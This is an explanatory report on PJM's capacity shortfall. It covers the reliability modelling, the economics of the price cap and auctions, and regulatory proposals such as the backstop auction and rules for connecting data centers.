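| Give recent storms more weight than old ones | Less than 0.4 points higher |

One point equals about 1,660 MW of installed capacity in 2028/2029, so the winter correction narrows the gap by much less than the 3.8 GW SemiAnalysis claims. Giving recent storms more weight doesn't narrow it at all in PJM's tests. Making all three changes would probably raise the target by two points or more. This estimate is rough because PJM tested the weather fix on data for 2026/2027 and the effects may interact.

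Ming and colleagues concluded that the model is "reasonable and fit-for-purpose". PJM paid for their review, but they also listed 14 possible improvements, and their figures are better documented than SemiAnalysis's. They partly supported the complaint that the model is a black box. They said the most important step PJM could take toward transparency is to publish the critical hours, along with demand and plant availability in each.

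PJM had already conceded part of the argument about winter in June 2025, when it acknowledged in a presentation that its method "may underrepresent some resources' full winter capability" (PJM 2025). In October 2024, when the market monitor raised the same issue, PJM had replied that some extra winter capacity might exist, but that the monitor had ignored whether the power lines could deliver it (PJM 2024). That objection still matters for the 8,000 MW, because PJM's studies of what the lines can carry assume summer output for these plants.

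### Stalled changes to the ratings

PJM proposed all three changes in 2025 and hoped to use them in the 2028/2029 auction, according to its *Executive Summary* (2025). *ELCCSTF Accreditation Proposal* (Bruno, 2025) describes new requirements for generators to prove their winter output in tests and offer it in the energy market. PJM would also study whether the grid could deliver the extra power.

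PJM's members voted on this plan and several alternatives on August 20, 2025, but none won the required two-thirds majority. The board had told PJM to keep working on the ratings, but as of February, PJM's *Effective Load Carrying Capability Senior Task Force Monthly Progress Report* (2026) still listed no completion date for that work.

A larger change would be to hold separate auctions for summer and winter, which an independent study recommended in December 2025 (PA Environment Daily, 2026). PJM could then buy extra winter output directly instead of combining both seasons into one annual rating.

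### What a 14.7% reserve means

The July 2026 auction left PJM with a reserve of 14.7%, the same percentage it targeted for 2021/2022. That percentage offers less protection now because more of the installed capacity is solar. The old target was also never really tested, since PJM's auction for that year secured a reserve of 21.5%. Winter Storm Elliott made supplies scarce even though the region had a reserve of 19.9% for 2022/2023.

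PJM expects "slimmer reserves and greater level of risk", but does not treat blackouts as certain. With reserves at the 20% target, it calculates an expected 0.348 hours of shortage a year, or about three and a half hours per decade. The risk is higher with reserves at 14.7%, but it can't be estimated by scaling up the 0.348 hours in proportion, because shortages grow faster than the gap in reserves.

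The closest published estimates come from a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, led by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics. In the study's model, under PJM's 2026 demand forecast, the region misses the standard of one shortage day in ten years in every year from 2027 through 2030. By 2030, the expected rate is 0.59 shortage days a year, or about one every 20 months. Without new data centers, the region meets the standard.

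These results depend heavily on the demand forecast. Synapse's *The Next Decade in PJM*, which used PJM's higher 2025 forecast, put the 2030 figure at 1.6 days. The worst case in the Pennsylvania study reaches 13.2 days, but it assumes data centers add more than 200 million MWh of demand between 2029 and 2030. That equals about 23,000 MW of constant demand, more than PJM forecasts for all data centers in 2028, so the case is better read as a stress test.

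The shortfall may also overstate the physical shortage in 2028/2029. The fleet in PJM's model had 154,234 MW of accredited capacity, about 5,050 MW more than PJM secured in the auction. If all of that fleet were counted, the region would be only about 1,780 MW short. Some of the extra capacity may well be running when a storm arrives, but PJM can't count on it because the owners haven't committed to be available.

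PJM's operators can also take several steps before anyone loses power. PJM (2026) planned for a summer day with very high demand, little solar power and no wind. It would schedule every available plant, cut off exports it has the right to recall, and call on 7,800 MW of demand response. To cover the remaining 2,800 MW, it would use plants' emergency output and buy whatever its neighbors could spare.

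The reliability model already includes demand response and some help from neighboring grids, so it shows a shortage only when those measures aren't enough. These shortages average about 5,150 MW, or 3% of peak demand. During one, utilities would probably cut off groups of customers in turn while most of the region kept its power. In winter, the people affected could lose electric heat during some of the coldest hours of the year.

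## Economic analyses: why record prices have brought little new supply

High capacity prices are supposed to pay for new plants when a region runs short, but the record prices since 2024 have attracted very few. New plants and upgrades will earn about $62 million of the $16.4 billion from PJM's July 2026 auction, and most of the rest will go to plants that were already running.

PJM and New Jersey's utility regulator think a price that lasts only one year is too brief and uncertain for investors. Some power companies and free-market groups blame the price cap. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate argues that data centers connect faster than anyone can build plants, whatever the price. All of them could be partly right, but they disagree about what would bring new supply in the 2030s.

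### A one-year price for a plant that lasts decades

Graf (2026), in *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, counts more than 40 GW of plants that private investors built under PJM's capacity market without guarantees from customers. Those investors also got a price for only one year at a time, so the one-year price can't fully explain why record prices have brought little new supply.

Graf, PJM's chief economist, was presenting PJM's May 2026 paper of the same name. PJM's explanation is that conditions have changed. The market's designers expected demand to grow slowly, plants to take about three years to build, and investors to accept yearly auction income. Large gas plants now cost far more and take longer to build, while data centers can connect much sooner.

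The 1,000 MW gas plant with a 78% rating shows what this means for an investor. Lahvis and colleagues report PJM's estimate that a new combined-cycle plant needs $813 per megawatt-day to cover its construction and other fixed costs. They compare that directly with the $325 cap, so this example treats both as amounts per accredited megawatt:

Yearly cost: 780 MW × $813 × 365 days = $231 million

Capacity revenue: 780 MW × $325 × 365 days = $92.5 million

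The plant would have to earn the other $139 million by selling energy and related services, after paying for its fuel. But PJM's estimate assumes a construction cost of $1,419 per kilowatt, which is out of date. PJM's paper lists several recent projects in the region at $2,100 to $2,300, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Report Offers 'Frank' Assessment Of Wholesale Electricity Market* (2026). At current costs, capacity revenue covers much less:

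| Construction cost per kilowatt | Yearly cost, $ million | Capacity revenue at the cap, $ million | Needed from energy sales after fuel, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,419 | 231 | 92.5 | 139 |
| $2,000 | 326 | 92.5 | 234 |
| $3,000 | 489 | 92.5 | 397 |

*The last two rows raise the yearly cost in proportion to the construction cost. This probably overstates it, because wages and maintenance don't rise as fast.*

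If the $2,000 plant ran 70% of the time, it would need to earn about $38 per MWh above its fuel cost. In 2023, the average energy price in PJM was only about $30 per MWh, and that had to cover fuel too. Monitoring Analytics calculates that a new combined-cycle plant would have earned 144% more from energy in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But a winter storm caused much of that increase, and a lender can't count on one every year.

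*At the cap, below CONE* (Haubert, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from the energy data firm Enverus, which finds that new combined-cycle plants are hard to finance at $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, even if capacity prices stay high.

How long a price lasts matters as much as how high it is. Lahvis and colleagues cite estimates by the consulting firm Brattle of the capacity price a new gas plant needs on top of its energy earnings. The lower estimates range from less than $200 to slightly more than $350 per megawatt-day, and the higher ones from nearly $400 to more than $500. By the lower estimates, a price of $325 could be enough for many plants if it lasted.

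Brattle also estimated what investors would want in the 2028/2029 auction if they expected cheaper plants to bring prices down later. Its answers ranged from $633 to $3,040. A simplified example shows how the figure can get so high. Suppose a plant needs an average of $300 for 20 years, but its owner expects only $150 a year after the first. Ignoring interest, the first year's price would have to be:

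(20 × $300) − (19 × $150) = $3,150

If the investor discounts future income at 10% a year, the answer falls to about $1,550, still nearly five times the cap.

Capacity prices fell for years before jumping in 2024, so investors have good reason to expect another drop. In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshop*, O'Connell (2026), who heads GridLab, describes a market where prices swing between the cost of a new plant and zero. O'Connell adds that developers can't predict their plants' future capacity ratings.

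Most developers bear this risk themselves. Lahvis and colleagues cite the market monitor's finding that 82.1% of the capacity sold in the auctions for 2025/2026 through 2027/2028 depended on market revenue. Among plants that had not started operating when they sold their capacity, the share was 96.3%. Those developers were willing to build without guaranteed income, so market revenue appears to be enough for some projects. The 96.3% figure doesn't measure how many other developers decided against building.

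### The credibility trap

PJM argues that its high prices also undermine themselves. It calls the problem a "credibility trap", which Graf describes as a loop:

1. A shortage raises the capacity price.
2. Most customers have no long-term contract to protect them, so their bills rise quickly.
3. Politicians step in to hold prices down.
4. Investors expect this to happen again, so they discount any high price they see.
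5. They build too little, and the shortage continues.

PJM's market designers assumed that long-term contracts would cover most customers and that the auction would set the price for only the small remainder. Constellation's *Root Causes of PJM's Resource Adequacy Challenges* (2026), a presentation by a large power producer, blames the lack of such contracts partly on the way states buy power for households that haven't chosen a supplier. Those purchases often follow PJM's annual price.

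The 2024 price jump, Pennsylvania's complaint and the resulting cap fit the first three steps well, but the effect on investors is harder to prove. Aurora Energy Research's *PJM Reliability Backstop Auction Considerations* (2026) reports that some developers say the market gives them too little certainty, partly because of political pressure to lower price caps. Developers would benefit from higher caps, so their statements are weaker evidence than a record of canceled projects would be.

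In a presentation to PJM's members, Shanker (2026) argues that PJM is making the trap worse. PJM acknowledges in its paper that prices must stay high "for an extended period" to attract new plants, but it keeps intervening. Shanker warns that special purchases of new capacity could stop a response that is only beginning. An investor relying on the auction price would have to worry that plants with guaranteed contracts will push it down.

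In New Jersey's study, Lahvis and colleagues accept most of PJM's diagnosis, concluding that one-year prices alone are not enough and that longer commitments may be necessary. But they are more sympathetic to the politicians. Because permits, equipment and grid connections prevent a quick response to high prices, they think a government that limits those prices may be acting on a legitimate concern. They also doubt that high or long-lasting prices would provide enough capacity at the lowest cost without other changes to the market.

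### Whether the price cap causes the shortage

R Street Institute's *Everything You Wanted to Know About PJM's Capacity Auction* notes that the shortfall has widened with every capped auction. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that the cap has broken the mechanism that brings in new plants. America's Power (2025), which represents coal generators, opposed the cap before FERC accepted it, quoting PJM's own statement that the capacity market was "just and reasonable" and "operating as designed" even without the cap.

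PJM tested part of this claim by rerunning the July 2026 auction without the cap and floor:

| | Actual auction | Without the cap and floor |
|---|---|---|
| Price in most of the region, per MW-day | $325.00 | $554.72 |
| Price in northern Illinois (ComEd), per MW-day | $325.00 | $776.69 |
| Capacity bought, MW | 138,317.8 | 138,394.6 |
| Price × quantity, $ billion | 16.4 | 29.7 |

The additional $13.3 billion would have bought about 77 extra megawatts. That is about $173 million per megawatt for one year, while a new gas plant costs $2 million to $3 million per megawatt to build.

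PJM reused the sellers' actual offers and notes that it doesn't know how they would have changed without the cap. Some sellers could have responded to a higher price even on short notice:

- Owners planned to export 2,334 MW of installed capacity or had otherwise removed it from PJM's supply, and some might have sold it in PJM instead.
- Another 6,203 MW stayed out of the auction, mostly because it had an exemption or wouldn't be available all year.
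- Customers could have offered more demand response, which is voluntary.

The shortfall was 8,716 MW of installed capacity. Even if a higher price had brought in everything in the first two groups, which is very unlikely, the region would still have been about 180 MW short.

Demand response, which might have filled the rest, has not grown with prices so far. Customers offered 8,010 MW of it, before ratings, in the July 2024 auction and 7,714 MW two years later, after three auctions with record prices. The new round-the-clock rule may have discouraged some customers. Still, demand response didn't increase when the price rose to more than ten times its 2024/2025 level, so it is hard to be confident that it would if the price rose from $325 to $555.

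The cap also came too late to stop most large gas plants from opening by June 2028. On a 44-month schedule, developers had to start by October 2024 to meet that date, two months before Pennsylvania filed its complaint. R Street is right that the shortfall grew while the cap was in force, but PJM's growing demand forecast explains that growth better than the cap does.

This evidence does not settle how the cap will affect supply in the 2030s. Developers decide whether to build based on many years of expected prices, and the rerun changed the price for only one year. If the price stayed at $554.72, the 1,000 MW gas plant would earn $158 million a year from capacity, $65 million more than at the cap. The $2,000-per-kilowatt version would then need to earn about $27 per MWh above its fuel cost from energy sales, instead of $38. Some plants would probably become worth building, though not necessarily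 enough to end the shortage.

Another objection to the cap, from the Buckeye Institute (2026), a think tank in Ohio, is that it hides price differences between locations. The rerun supports this. Without the cap, capacity in northern Illinois would have cost $222 more per megawatt-day than elsewhere, so developers would have seen that new supply was most valuable there.

### Higher prices when nobody can build fast enough

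Felder and El Atieh (2026) argue in *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications* that the root cause of the shortage is that utilities are connecting large data centers faster than anyone can build the plants to serve them. They reject the idea that prices, missing contracts or politicians caused it, and write that "the problem is that higher prices will not solve the problem." They spoke for the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents utility customers, and called their remarks preliminary.

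In a 1996 article, Felder and the economist Adam Jaffe observed that in industries with large fixed costs, such as mining and manufacturing, customers who offer to pay more usually still have to wait. The gas turbine market, where prices and backlogs have risen together, is a good current example.

Utilities have traditionally managed this problem without relying on price. They make a large new customer wait until the infrastructure is ready, or they connect it on the condition that they can interrupt its service. Felder and El Atieh want PJM to consider both options for data centers. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2025) had already supported a proposal to make data centers bring their own capacity.

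If supply can't increase, a higher price mostly moves money from customers to existing generators. Lahvis and colleagues cite an NRDC estimate that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply.

Payments to existing plants can help keep them from closing before the region can replace them. Constellation points out that old plants need investment too. It puts the cost of relicensing a nuclear unit at $250 million or more, and of converting a coal plant to gas at $250 million to $500 million. Concentric Energy Advisors' *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction Hits Price Cap* cites the 1,100 MW of plants that canceled their retirements as evidence that owners respond to prices.

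But keeping these plants open probably does not require prices above the cap. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 1,000 MW nuclear unit earns about $114 million a year from capacity alone, enough to cover a $250 million relicensing in a little over two years. The monitor estimates that an owner saves about $149 per megawatt-day by closing a combined-cycle gas plant, which is less than half the cap. Some old plants cost much more to keep open, and they are the best argument for a higher price.

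The advocate's argument is therefore strong for the next few years, when almost nothing ordered now could be ready. It is weaker for later years, because a gas turbine ordered in 2026 could be running between 2030 and 2032, and the prices developers expect for those years can affect supply. Felder and El Atieh reply that PJM hasn't shown that higher prices and longer contracts would restore the balance. They are right, but they haven't shown that higher prices would fail to do so once the delays ease.

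Constellation, by contrast, argues that data centers have "accelerated and exacerbated, but not caused" PJM's problems, and that rising costs, slow construction and uncertain income would have led to a shortage anyway. A shortage may have come eventually, but the monitor's figures suggest that the 2028/2029 auction would have had a surplus of about 13,000 MW without data centers, so it is hard to see them as only an aggravating factor.

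### PJM's three paths

PJM (2026) did not recommend a solution in its May paper. It outlined three paths, which the region could combine:

| | Main change | PJM's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | Long-term contracts cover most demand before the auction | 2–4 years |
| Path B | Some customers accept less reliable service during a shortage | Soon for new data centers, longer for wider use |
| Path C | Generators earn more from energy and less from capacity | About a decade |

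Path A addresses the credibility trap most directly. If suppliers had bought most of their capacity years earlier at fixed prices, a jump in the auction price would barely affect households, and politicians would have less reason to cap it. Constellation supports using contracts to protect customers while leaving the auction price free to rise.

However, suppliers would be signing these contracts during a shortage, and Felder and El Atieh warn that customers could be stuck with high prices for years. They also warn that PJM's suggested contracts may still be too short for developers. Lahvis and colleagues add that long contracts shift risk from investors to customers, who would keep paying even if the data centers never came. They favor keeping the existing auction and adding a limited number of contracts, and they want data centers to pay for the supply built for them and bear its risk.

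Path B allows for the possibility that new supply may take a long time or never arrive. PJM would cut power to data centers without their own supply before other customers. States could later choose different levels of reliability, but regulators and legislatures would have to agree.

Path C would let energy prices rise much higher when the grid is under stress. PJM argues that customers would pay less for capacity in return and that energy contracts are easier to finance, because energy is a standard product and depends less on PJM's rules. Felder and El Atieh are unconvinced, because someone still has to set the very high shortage prices, and a regulator could lower those too.

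Lahvis and colleagues report that the market monitor also objects to Path C, arguing that moving revenue from capacity to energy would not change the basic problem of connecting data centers without plants to serve them. Monitoring Analytics (2026) opposes a related PJM proposal to raise the prices paid for reserves, the plants that stand ready in case others fail. It notes that energy prices already rise in several ways during a shortage, and that the proposal lacks protection against sellers with market power.

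Utility Dive reported that the monitor has called for a separate capacity auction for data centers, to keep them from setting the price for everyone else, and has warned of a possible return to cost-of-service regulation. Under that system, state regulators approve a utility's plants and customers pay for them regardless of market prices.

Some smaller changes could help under any of these paths. Lahvis and colleagues recommend separate summer and winter auctions, and the July 2026 results show why. Sellers offered 1,200 MW of winter-only capacity, but PJM's rules require each megawatt to be matched with summer capacity, and only 330 MW was matched. The other 870 MW, all of it wind, went unsold even though PJM expects most of its shortages in winter. This unsold capacity was more than eleven times what PJM would have gained by removing the cap.

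They also suggest considering an auction held a year or less before delivery. As O'Connell argues, three years' notice is too short for most developers, and demand forecasts made that far ahead can be badly wrong. A later auction would use a better forecast, though owners of existing plants would have less time to plan repairs or retirements.

In September 2026, PJM received 33 papers from companies, consumer advocates, researchers and PJM's market monitor. As of late November, the page for its *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshops* listed no further meetings.

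### What each explanation predicts for 2029 and after

S&P Global (2026) projects a shortfall of 15 GW by 2030. PJM's own projection, which Lahvis and colleagues cite, is 50 to 60 GW within the next decade. Graf expects a "decade-long transition". The competing explanations imply different ways out:

| Explanation | 2029/2030 | The 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Investors don't trust one-year prices | Shortage, with the price at the cap | Little new supply unless developers get long contracts |
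| The price cap discourages supply | Shortage, with the price at the cap | Much higher prices and more building if the cap ends, continued shortage if it doesn't |
| Data centers connect too fast | Shortage, unless data centers wait or bring their own supply | Shortage until construction catches up or data center growth slows |

The December 2026 auction for 2029/2030 is therefore unlikely to settle the argument. The next auction, scheduled for May 2027, covers 2030/2031 and would be the first without the cap unless FERC extends the cap again. If a higher price then brought in thousands of megawatts of demand response and capacity now committed for export, the cap's critics would have much better evidence. A lack of new gas plants would be less informative, because many developers still couldn't get a turbine in time.

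A better test of investors' confidence will come in 2028, when PJM expects to finish studying the projects that applied by April 2026. Developers proposed 105.8 GW of gas plants in that round while the cap was in force, but applying costs far less than building. If they order turbines and build without long contracts, PJM's account of the credibility trap will look too pessimistic. If they cancel even though prices are high and turbines are available, construction delays alone can't explain the lack of new supply.

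## Regulatory filings: proposals to add supply or limit demand

Higher prices can add little supply before 2028, so PJM, the White House, state governors and the market monitor have all proposed more direct measures. Most of these exist only as filings, so they aren't evidence of what anyone will build. In the fall of 2026, FERC suspended one of PJM's two main proposals and rejected most of the other. An extension of the price cap took effect, but it adds no supply.

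### The January 2026 principles

In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states sent PJM a Statement of Principles, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). In the nonbinding statement, they called for an emergency auction that would give new plants 15-year contracts and asked PJM to extend the price cap to two more auctions.

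PJM's board published its own plan for a special auction at about the same time. The White House and the governors wanted data center developers to sign contracts for the new supply, while the board would have charged utilities and other companies that supply power to customers, Utility Dive reported. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, was encouraged that PJM and its members were cooperating more than before, but the auction later stalled over who would pay.

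The proposal to extend the cap on capacity prices was easier to settle. PJM argued that capped prices would still encourage owners to keep existing plants open while protecting customers from unnecessarily high prices. FERC agreed in April, describing the extension as a way to keep prices stable while PJM considers larger reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

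Commissioner David Rosner supported the extension but wrote that PJM had been in "a constant state of triage" since FERC made it pause its auctions during a dispute that began with a 2016 complaint.

### How the backstop auction would work

The backstop auction, PJM's main proposal for adding supply, would be a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the 6,831 MW gap left by the July 2026 auction. PJM's board first planned it for 2027, then moved it up to September 2026. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, said waiting would bring "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*, 2026).

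PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) lays out the rules that the board approved in July:

1. PJM starts with the 6,831 MW shortfall. It subtracts new supply that others have already arranged, along with any demand that large customers have committed to cut.
2. Developers of new plants offer a price per megawatt-day. Contracts can run for up to 15 years, from June 2028 through May 2043.
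3. PJM chooses the offers with the earliest delivery year first, then the cheapest.
4. Each winner gets the price it asked for. One offer can exceed $555 per megawatt-day, but the average of all the accepted offers can't.

The winners also have to offer their capacity in PJM's regular auctions at a price of zero. Customers then cover the difference between the regular auction price and the contract price. Suppose the 1,000 MW gas plant with 780 MW to sell wins a contract at $500, and the regular auction ends at $325:

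780 MW × ($500 − $325) × 365 days = $49.8 million a year

If the auction price rose above $500, the plant's owner would pay back the difference. The owner would therefore have a steady price for capacity, though not for energy.

Filling the whole gap at the $555 limit would cost about $1.4 billion a year. If the regular auction price stayed at $325, it would cover about $810 million of that, and customers would pay the other $570 million or so in addition.

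Plants can open as late as June 1, 2032. A plant that opened on that date would get an 11-year contract, because every contract ends in May 2043. PJM's preference for early delivery helps batteries and upgrades to existing plants, even if a large gas plant would be cheaper. Winning projects get no special treatment in the interconnection queue, so projects that already have interconnection agreements have a large advantage.

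The developer of a late plant pays a penalty of 20% of the plant's contract price for up to three years, after which PJM cancels the contract. For the gas plant in the example, the penalty is about $28 million a year, or $85 million over three years. A developer could still find it worthwhile to abandon a plant that costs $2 billion to $3 billion if its costs rose sharply. Developers owe no penalty if grid upgrades are the only cause of the delay.

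Developers might have built some of the new capacity anyway. The rules exclude plants that have already sold capacity in a regular auction, but a developer who was planning to build and hadn't yet made an offer could qualify. The auction would then give that developer a better contract without adding a plant. PJM can't easily tell which projects depend on the contract.

PJM is also matching large customers directly with developers. In these deals, the customer agrees to pay for the power, which avoids most of the dispute over costs. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes rounds of matching that last six to nine months, and developers who don't find a customer can bid in the backstop auction.

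### Who would pay for it

PJM would divide the cost among local areas according to how much their forecast demand grows between the summers of 2026 and 2028. An area expected to account for 20% of the growth would pay 20% of the cost. The shares would stay fixed for 15 years, even if an area's data centers were never built.

Each local utility would then assign its area's share of the cost to particular customers. PJM can't require a state to make data centers pay, because states set retail rates. If a utility didn't assign the cost, PJM would spread it across all customers in the area, including households. PJM acknowledged that its plan depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

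The rules would also require a utility to pay the rest of its share or take over the contracts before taking its power lines out of PJM. Utilities that supply themselves outside PJM's auctions would not take part or pay.

PJM filed the plan on July 31 and expected to start taking offers on September 30. According to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026), FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. PJM then postponed the auction. FERC had accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, the longest suspension the Federal Power Act allows.

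The Department of Energy backed FERC. The department wants large customers to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need, and it urged PJM to track data center projects continuously. In a filing quoted in Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026), the department argued that these records could help PJM charge the customers responsible for the investment if a developer cancels or shrinks a project.

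PJM filed a revised plan on October 29. Marcellus Drilling News reported that it changed the three things FERC had objected to, mostly as FERC had suggested. Bidding would now open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would announce winners on May 10. This returns the auction to 2027, which PJM's board had considered too late.

The consulting firm ICF, which Howland cites, says the revised plan lowers the risk for utilities. Jefferies estimates that the auction may also shrink to as little as 630 MW. That could be too little if utilities have only postponed data centers.

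### Connect and manage

PJM's other main proposal, known as connect and manage, would let data centers connect before there is enough capacity for them. In a shortage, PJM would cut their power first.

The board's January version covered new projects larger than 50 MW. Those that brought their own generation would get a faster connection, while those that relied on the grid would face power cuts, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*. The July version called this arrangement the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. GridBeyond's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing on Reliability Backstop Procurement* adds that PJM would keep a registry of large customers to help run the service and improve its forecasts.

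A data center that must keep running would need its own backup power. Winter shortages in PJM's reliability model last 4.4 hours on average, so a battery or diesel generator that could run for only two hours would often run out too soon. PJM would also cut power to these data centers before other customers, so their interruptions could be more frequent and longer than the model shows for the region as a whole.

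Under the plan, data centers could open years earlier than if they waited for new plants, and other customers wouldn't have to buy capacity for rare emergencies. The plan would do less to hold down energy prices, because the data centers would still use power during all the other hours of the year.

In October, FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that cutting off large customers who don't bring new generation intrudes on the states' authority and appears discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC kept two small parts, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

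Data center companies raised similar objections in 2025, when PJM suggested an earlier version of the rule. They argued that it would single them out for worse service and that PJM had no authority over retail customers. The argument about authority is strong after FERC's ruling. States or utilities could still impose similar conditions, but 13 states would have to act separately, and some may prefer to attract data centers.

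The argument about discrimination is harder to settle. A new factory that used 300 MW around the clock would need the same capacity as a data center with the same load, so a rule for data centers alone would be difficult to defend. PJM's January plan applied to any project above a certain size, but it would still have given two customers of the same size different service depending on whether they had brought new generation.

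The monitor and Pennsylvania's consumer advocate reply that this difference matters because a data center with its own new plant doesn't worsen the shortage, while one without uses capacity that existing customers need.

### The monitor's alternatives

The market monitor would make large new data centers wait until there is enough capacity to serve them reliably. A developer could avoid the wait by bringing new supply. Data centers that wait could not use the spare capacity that exists on most days, as they could under connect and manage, but supply would be more certain during a shortage.

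The developers would bear the cost of waiting, including lost revenue from buildings they couldn't use. Other customers would pay less for capacity, and owners of existing plants would earn less from the auctions.

How much the rule could help depends on when it starts, because data centers that are already running would not have to leave. If their demand grows at a steady rate from its July 2025 level to PJM's forecast of 21,470 MW for summer 2028, the remaining growth will look roughly like this:

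| Rule begins | Data center demand already running, MW | Growth still to come by summer 2028, MW | Reduction in the reliability requirement, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 13,200 | 8,200 | 7,700 |
| July 2027 | 15,600 | 5,900 | 5,600 |

A rule that stopped all further growth in data center demand from January 2027 could eliminate the 6,831 MW shortfall, but the same rule starting six months later could not do so by itself. The actual effect would be smaller because some data centers would bring their own supply and others may already have contracts that entitle them to connect.

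The market monitor's rule, which would make data centers wait to connect, has no clear legal basis. If cutting power to a data center intrudes on a state's authority, refusing to connect one probably does too. States have the authority to impose a wait, but a state that did so alone would lose data centers to its neighbors while its customers still paid the regional capacity price.

The monitor has also called for a separate capacity auction for data centers, which would shift costs without freeing up power. If other customers had been given first claim on the capacity secured in July 2026, about 13,350 MW would have been left for data centers, a third less than the 20,184 MW they needed. Data centers would have paid the maximum price for it, while other customers would have had a surplus and paid a much lower price.

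### FERC's June 2026 orders

In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM and other grid operators to "show cause", meaning to defend their existing rules for connecting large customers or propose changes. PJM asked FERC to pause its case while PJM worked on a proposal. In an August order, FERC (2026) described the plans, which included new transmission services for large customers with flexible demand and better studies of power plants built near the customers they serve.

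In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). A joint study could show when a data center and a nearby plant need fewer new power lines together than they would separately. But the proposal doesn't shorten the wait for a turbine, and a plant that enters a new one-year study has little chance of opening before June 2029.

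Another June order dealt with large customers that have their own generators. Such a customer may be able to subtract, or "net", the generator's output from its demand, so that PJM buys less capacity for that customer. If the generator then fails, the customer may draw grid power that nobody has paid to reserve.

FERC upheld a 50 MW threshold for limiting the use of on-site power plants to avoid capacity charges, according to Blank Rome (2026), a law firm. FERC accepted that the limits could have economic costs but weighed them against reliability and the risk of shifting costs to other customers. The order makes it harder for data centers to avoid these charges, but it doesn't add capacity and could raise the amount PJM has to buy.

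### Keeping old plants running

The quickest way to have more capacity in 2028 is to keep old plants from closing. Owners have already canceled the retirement of about 1,100 MW because of higher prices. PJM and the federal government can also intervene directly.

PJM uses "reliability must-run" contracts when closing a plant would overload nearby power lines. The owner agrees to keep the plant open, and customers cover its costs. In February 2025, FERC let PJM count some of these plants in the July and December 2025 auctions, the American Public Power Association reported. That lowered the amount PJM had to buy from other suppliers but added no new plants. The order covered capacity only through May 2028.

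Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order a plant to run in an emergency. In 2025, the department used this authority to keep two units of the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia open past their retirement date. The units burn oil and gas and have about 760 MW of installed capacity. Public interest groups challenged the order, and the department defended its finding that the region faced a potential shortage.

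These orders last up to 90 days, though the department can renew them. They can keep a plant available for the next heat wave, but an owner can't use one to promise capacity for the year starting in June 2028. Customers pay to keep open a plant that its owner had decided to close.

The department has also issued shorter-term emergency orders at PJM's request. The order of September 1, 2026, allowed PJM to run specified plants as needed and call on customers' backup generators as a last resort, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). An order of July 14 gave PJM similar powers. Backup generators could prevent some outages during an emergency, but PJM doesn't count this use toward its capacity requirement.

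### How many megawatts could come in time

The estimates below measure accredited capacity, or the equivalent reduction in PJM's requirement. They are upper limits rather than forecasts, and they can't be added together because several measures would apply to the same data centers.

| Measure | Who pays | Status in early December 2026 | By June 2028 | By June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap extension | Generators, through lower revenue | Applied in July 2026, also covers the December 9 auction | None | None |
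| Backstop auction | Customers in areas with growing demand | Suspended, revised plan filed | A few hundred MW | About 1,900 MW |
| Connect and manage | Data centers, through backup power and interruptions | Mostly rejected | None unless states act or PJM revives it | None unless states act or PJM revives it |
| Making data centers wait | Data center developers | Proposed | 7,700 MW | 13,000 MW |
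| Separate auction for data centers | Data centers | Proposed | None | None |
| Joint study of plants and large customers | Developers and large customers | Filed in November | None | Close to none |
| Federal orders for old plants | Customers | Renewable every 90 days | Less than 760 MW | Less than 760 MW |

*The estimates for making data centers wait assume that the rule begins in January 2027. The June 2029 figure also assumes that data centers account for all the growth in PJM's forecast for 2029/2030.*

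The backstop estimates depend mainly on batteries. Auction winners would have less than 13 months between May 10, 2027, and June 1, 2028, so only projects that are already well advanced could open in time. The estimate for June 2029 assumes that half the battery capacity in PJM's second transition group wins a contract and opens by then. If the auction buys only 630 MW, the backstop can add no more than that.

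Measures that limit demand could therefore have a much larger effect by 2028 than measures that add supply. But they have the weakest legal basis, and none of the large ones is in force.

### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the December 9 auction for 2029/2030 until it removed data centers from its forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and cost customers billions of dollars, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states then took the request to FERC.

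PJM and its board answered that the price cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive, Focal News reported on December 2. FERC had not announced a decision by then.

The cap limits the cost, but customers could still overpay by about $7 billion if removing data centers would have lowered the price to near the floor.

A short delay to wait for PJM's January forecast would probably not be enough. If the same plants committed their capacity again, PJM would have about 146,000 MW for 2029/2030. The price would fall below the cap only if the requirement dropped by more than 11,000 MW:

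158,712 MW − (146,000 MW ÷ 0.99) ≈ 11,240 MW

That equals about 12,200 MW of peak demand. Utilities have lowered their forecasts, but Jefferies' lowest estimate for the backstop auction is only about 6,200 MW below PJM's original target. Even a cut of that size would leave the price at the cap. Customers would benefit much more if PJM removed most data centers from the auction, as the monitor wants, but that would require a new rule.

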